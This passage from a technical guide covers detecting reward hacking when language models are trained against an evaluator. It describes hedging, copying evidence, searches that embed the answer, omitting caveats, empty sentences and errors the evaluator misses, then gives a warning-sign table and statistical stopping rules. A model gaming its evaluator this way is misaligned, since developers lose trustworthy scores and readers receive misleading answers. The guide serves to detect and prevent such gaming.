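| Writing searches that already contain the intended answer | Similarity between search and answer | 0.41 | 0.38 before reinforcement learning |
| Vague wording | Specific medical terms per sentence | 2.3 | 2.1 when rewarded only for correct answers |
| Close paraphrase | ROUGE-L overlap with the evidence | 0.34 | 0.31 before reinforcement learning |

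They also read 50 outputs and found that 78% combined several passages. These results make wholesale exploitation unlikely, but the checks could miss subtler forms of it.

Averages can hide a shortcut the model uses only occasionally. If an exact copy scores 1, the rise in overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 could mean that every sentence moved slightly closer to the evidence, or that about 4% of sentences became exact copies. Counting medical terms also misses hedging, since "may reduce cardiovascular deaths" contains the same terms as "reduces cardiovascular deaths". When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of the consistency reward, they observed hedging, and accuracy fell by a point. So a check that finds nothing at one setting has to be repeated at others.

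These checks also cannot detect misleading emphasis or missing caveats, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Their example of a well-supported answer may illustrate the problem. The model retrieved a trial in which a diabetes drug reduced major cardiovascular events by 14% and cardiovascular deaths by 38%, but its answer mentions only the 38%. The claim is accurate and correctly cited, yet it might give a reader too favorable an impression of the drug.

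A more convincing test replaced the retrieved passages with passages for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the model trained with the full reward, but by only 5.2 points for the model rewarded just for correct answers, which had evidently relied more on memory. Developers can test a summarizer in a similar way: if they change the Harwick article so that the council votes to keep the pool open, the summary should change too.

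Human ratings also support the improvement. Physicians who did not know which model had written each answer rated use of evidence 4.32 out of 5 for the model trained with the full reward and 2.87 for the model rewarded only for correctness. When omissions could be dangerous, developers should also ask experts whether an output leaves out anything that would change a reader's decision.

### Warning signs and when to stop

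| Warning sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate rises but human-judged consistency does not | The generator writes errors that the evaluator misses | Label accepted outputs, retrain the evaluator and restart from the original generator |
| The training evaluator's score rises much faster than the held-out evaluator's | Overfitting the evaluator | Return to an earlier round and retrain or replace the evaluator |
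| Both evaluators' scores rise but human ratings do not | Shared biases, or a score that measures the wrong property | Choose a more different held-out evaluator and rely on human labels |
| Copying rises | The evaluator favors wording close to the source | Withhold credit for copied sentences, unless readers want quotations |
| More outputs are consistent, but the share of supported claims is unchanged | Shorter outputs | Reward coverage and compare outputs of similar length |
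| Refusals or empty sentences increase | The evaluator accepts text that says almost nothing | Withhold credit for empty sentences and reward only justified refusals |
| Coverage falls while consistency rises | The generator leaves out difficult facts | Add a reward for coverage or relevance |
| Outputs barely change when the source does | The generator relies on memory | Train and test on sources with altered facts |

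The decision to stop should depend on human labels and the measures in the test plan, not on the training evaluator's score. Before the first round, developers choose the smallest gain that would justify another round, for example five points. After each round, they compare the new generator with the best earlier version on paired human labels and apply two rules:

- Adopt the new version only if the 95% interval for the change in consistency lies entirely above zero and no other measure has crossed its limit.
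- Stop if a measure has crossed its limit, or if the whole interval lies below five points.

With 625 pairs, of which 20% change verdict, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. A measured gain of six points gives an interval from 2.5 to 9.5, so developers adopt the new version and continue. A gain of one point gives an interval from −2.5 to 4.5, so they keep the old version and stop. A gain of three points gives an interval from −0.5 to 6.5, which doesn't show whether to adopt the new version or stop, so they should label more pairs before deciding. If they stop because a measure crossed its limit, they can start a new loop after correcting the reward or the evaluator.

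Repeated testing makes a lucky result more likely. A generator that never improves has about a 2.5% chance of appearing better in any one round, and up to a 12% chance of appearing better at least once in five rounds. Developers should compare the chosen version with the original generator once more, on the sources they kept untouched, and report that result as the improvement.
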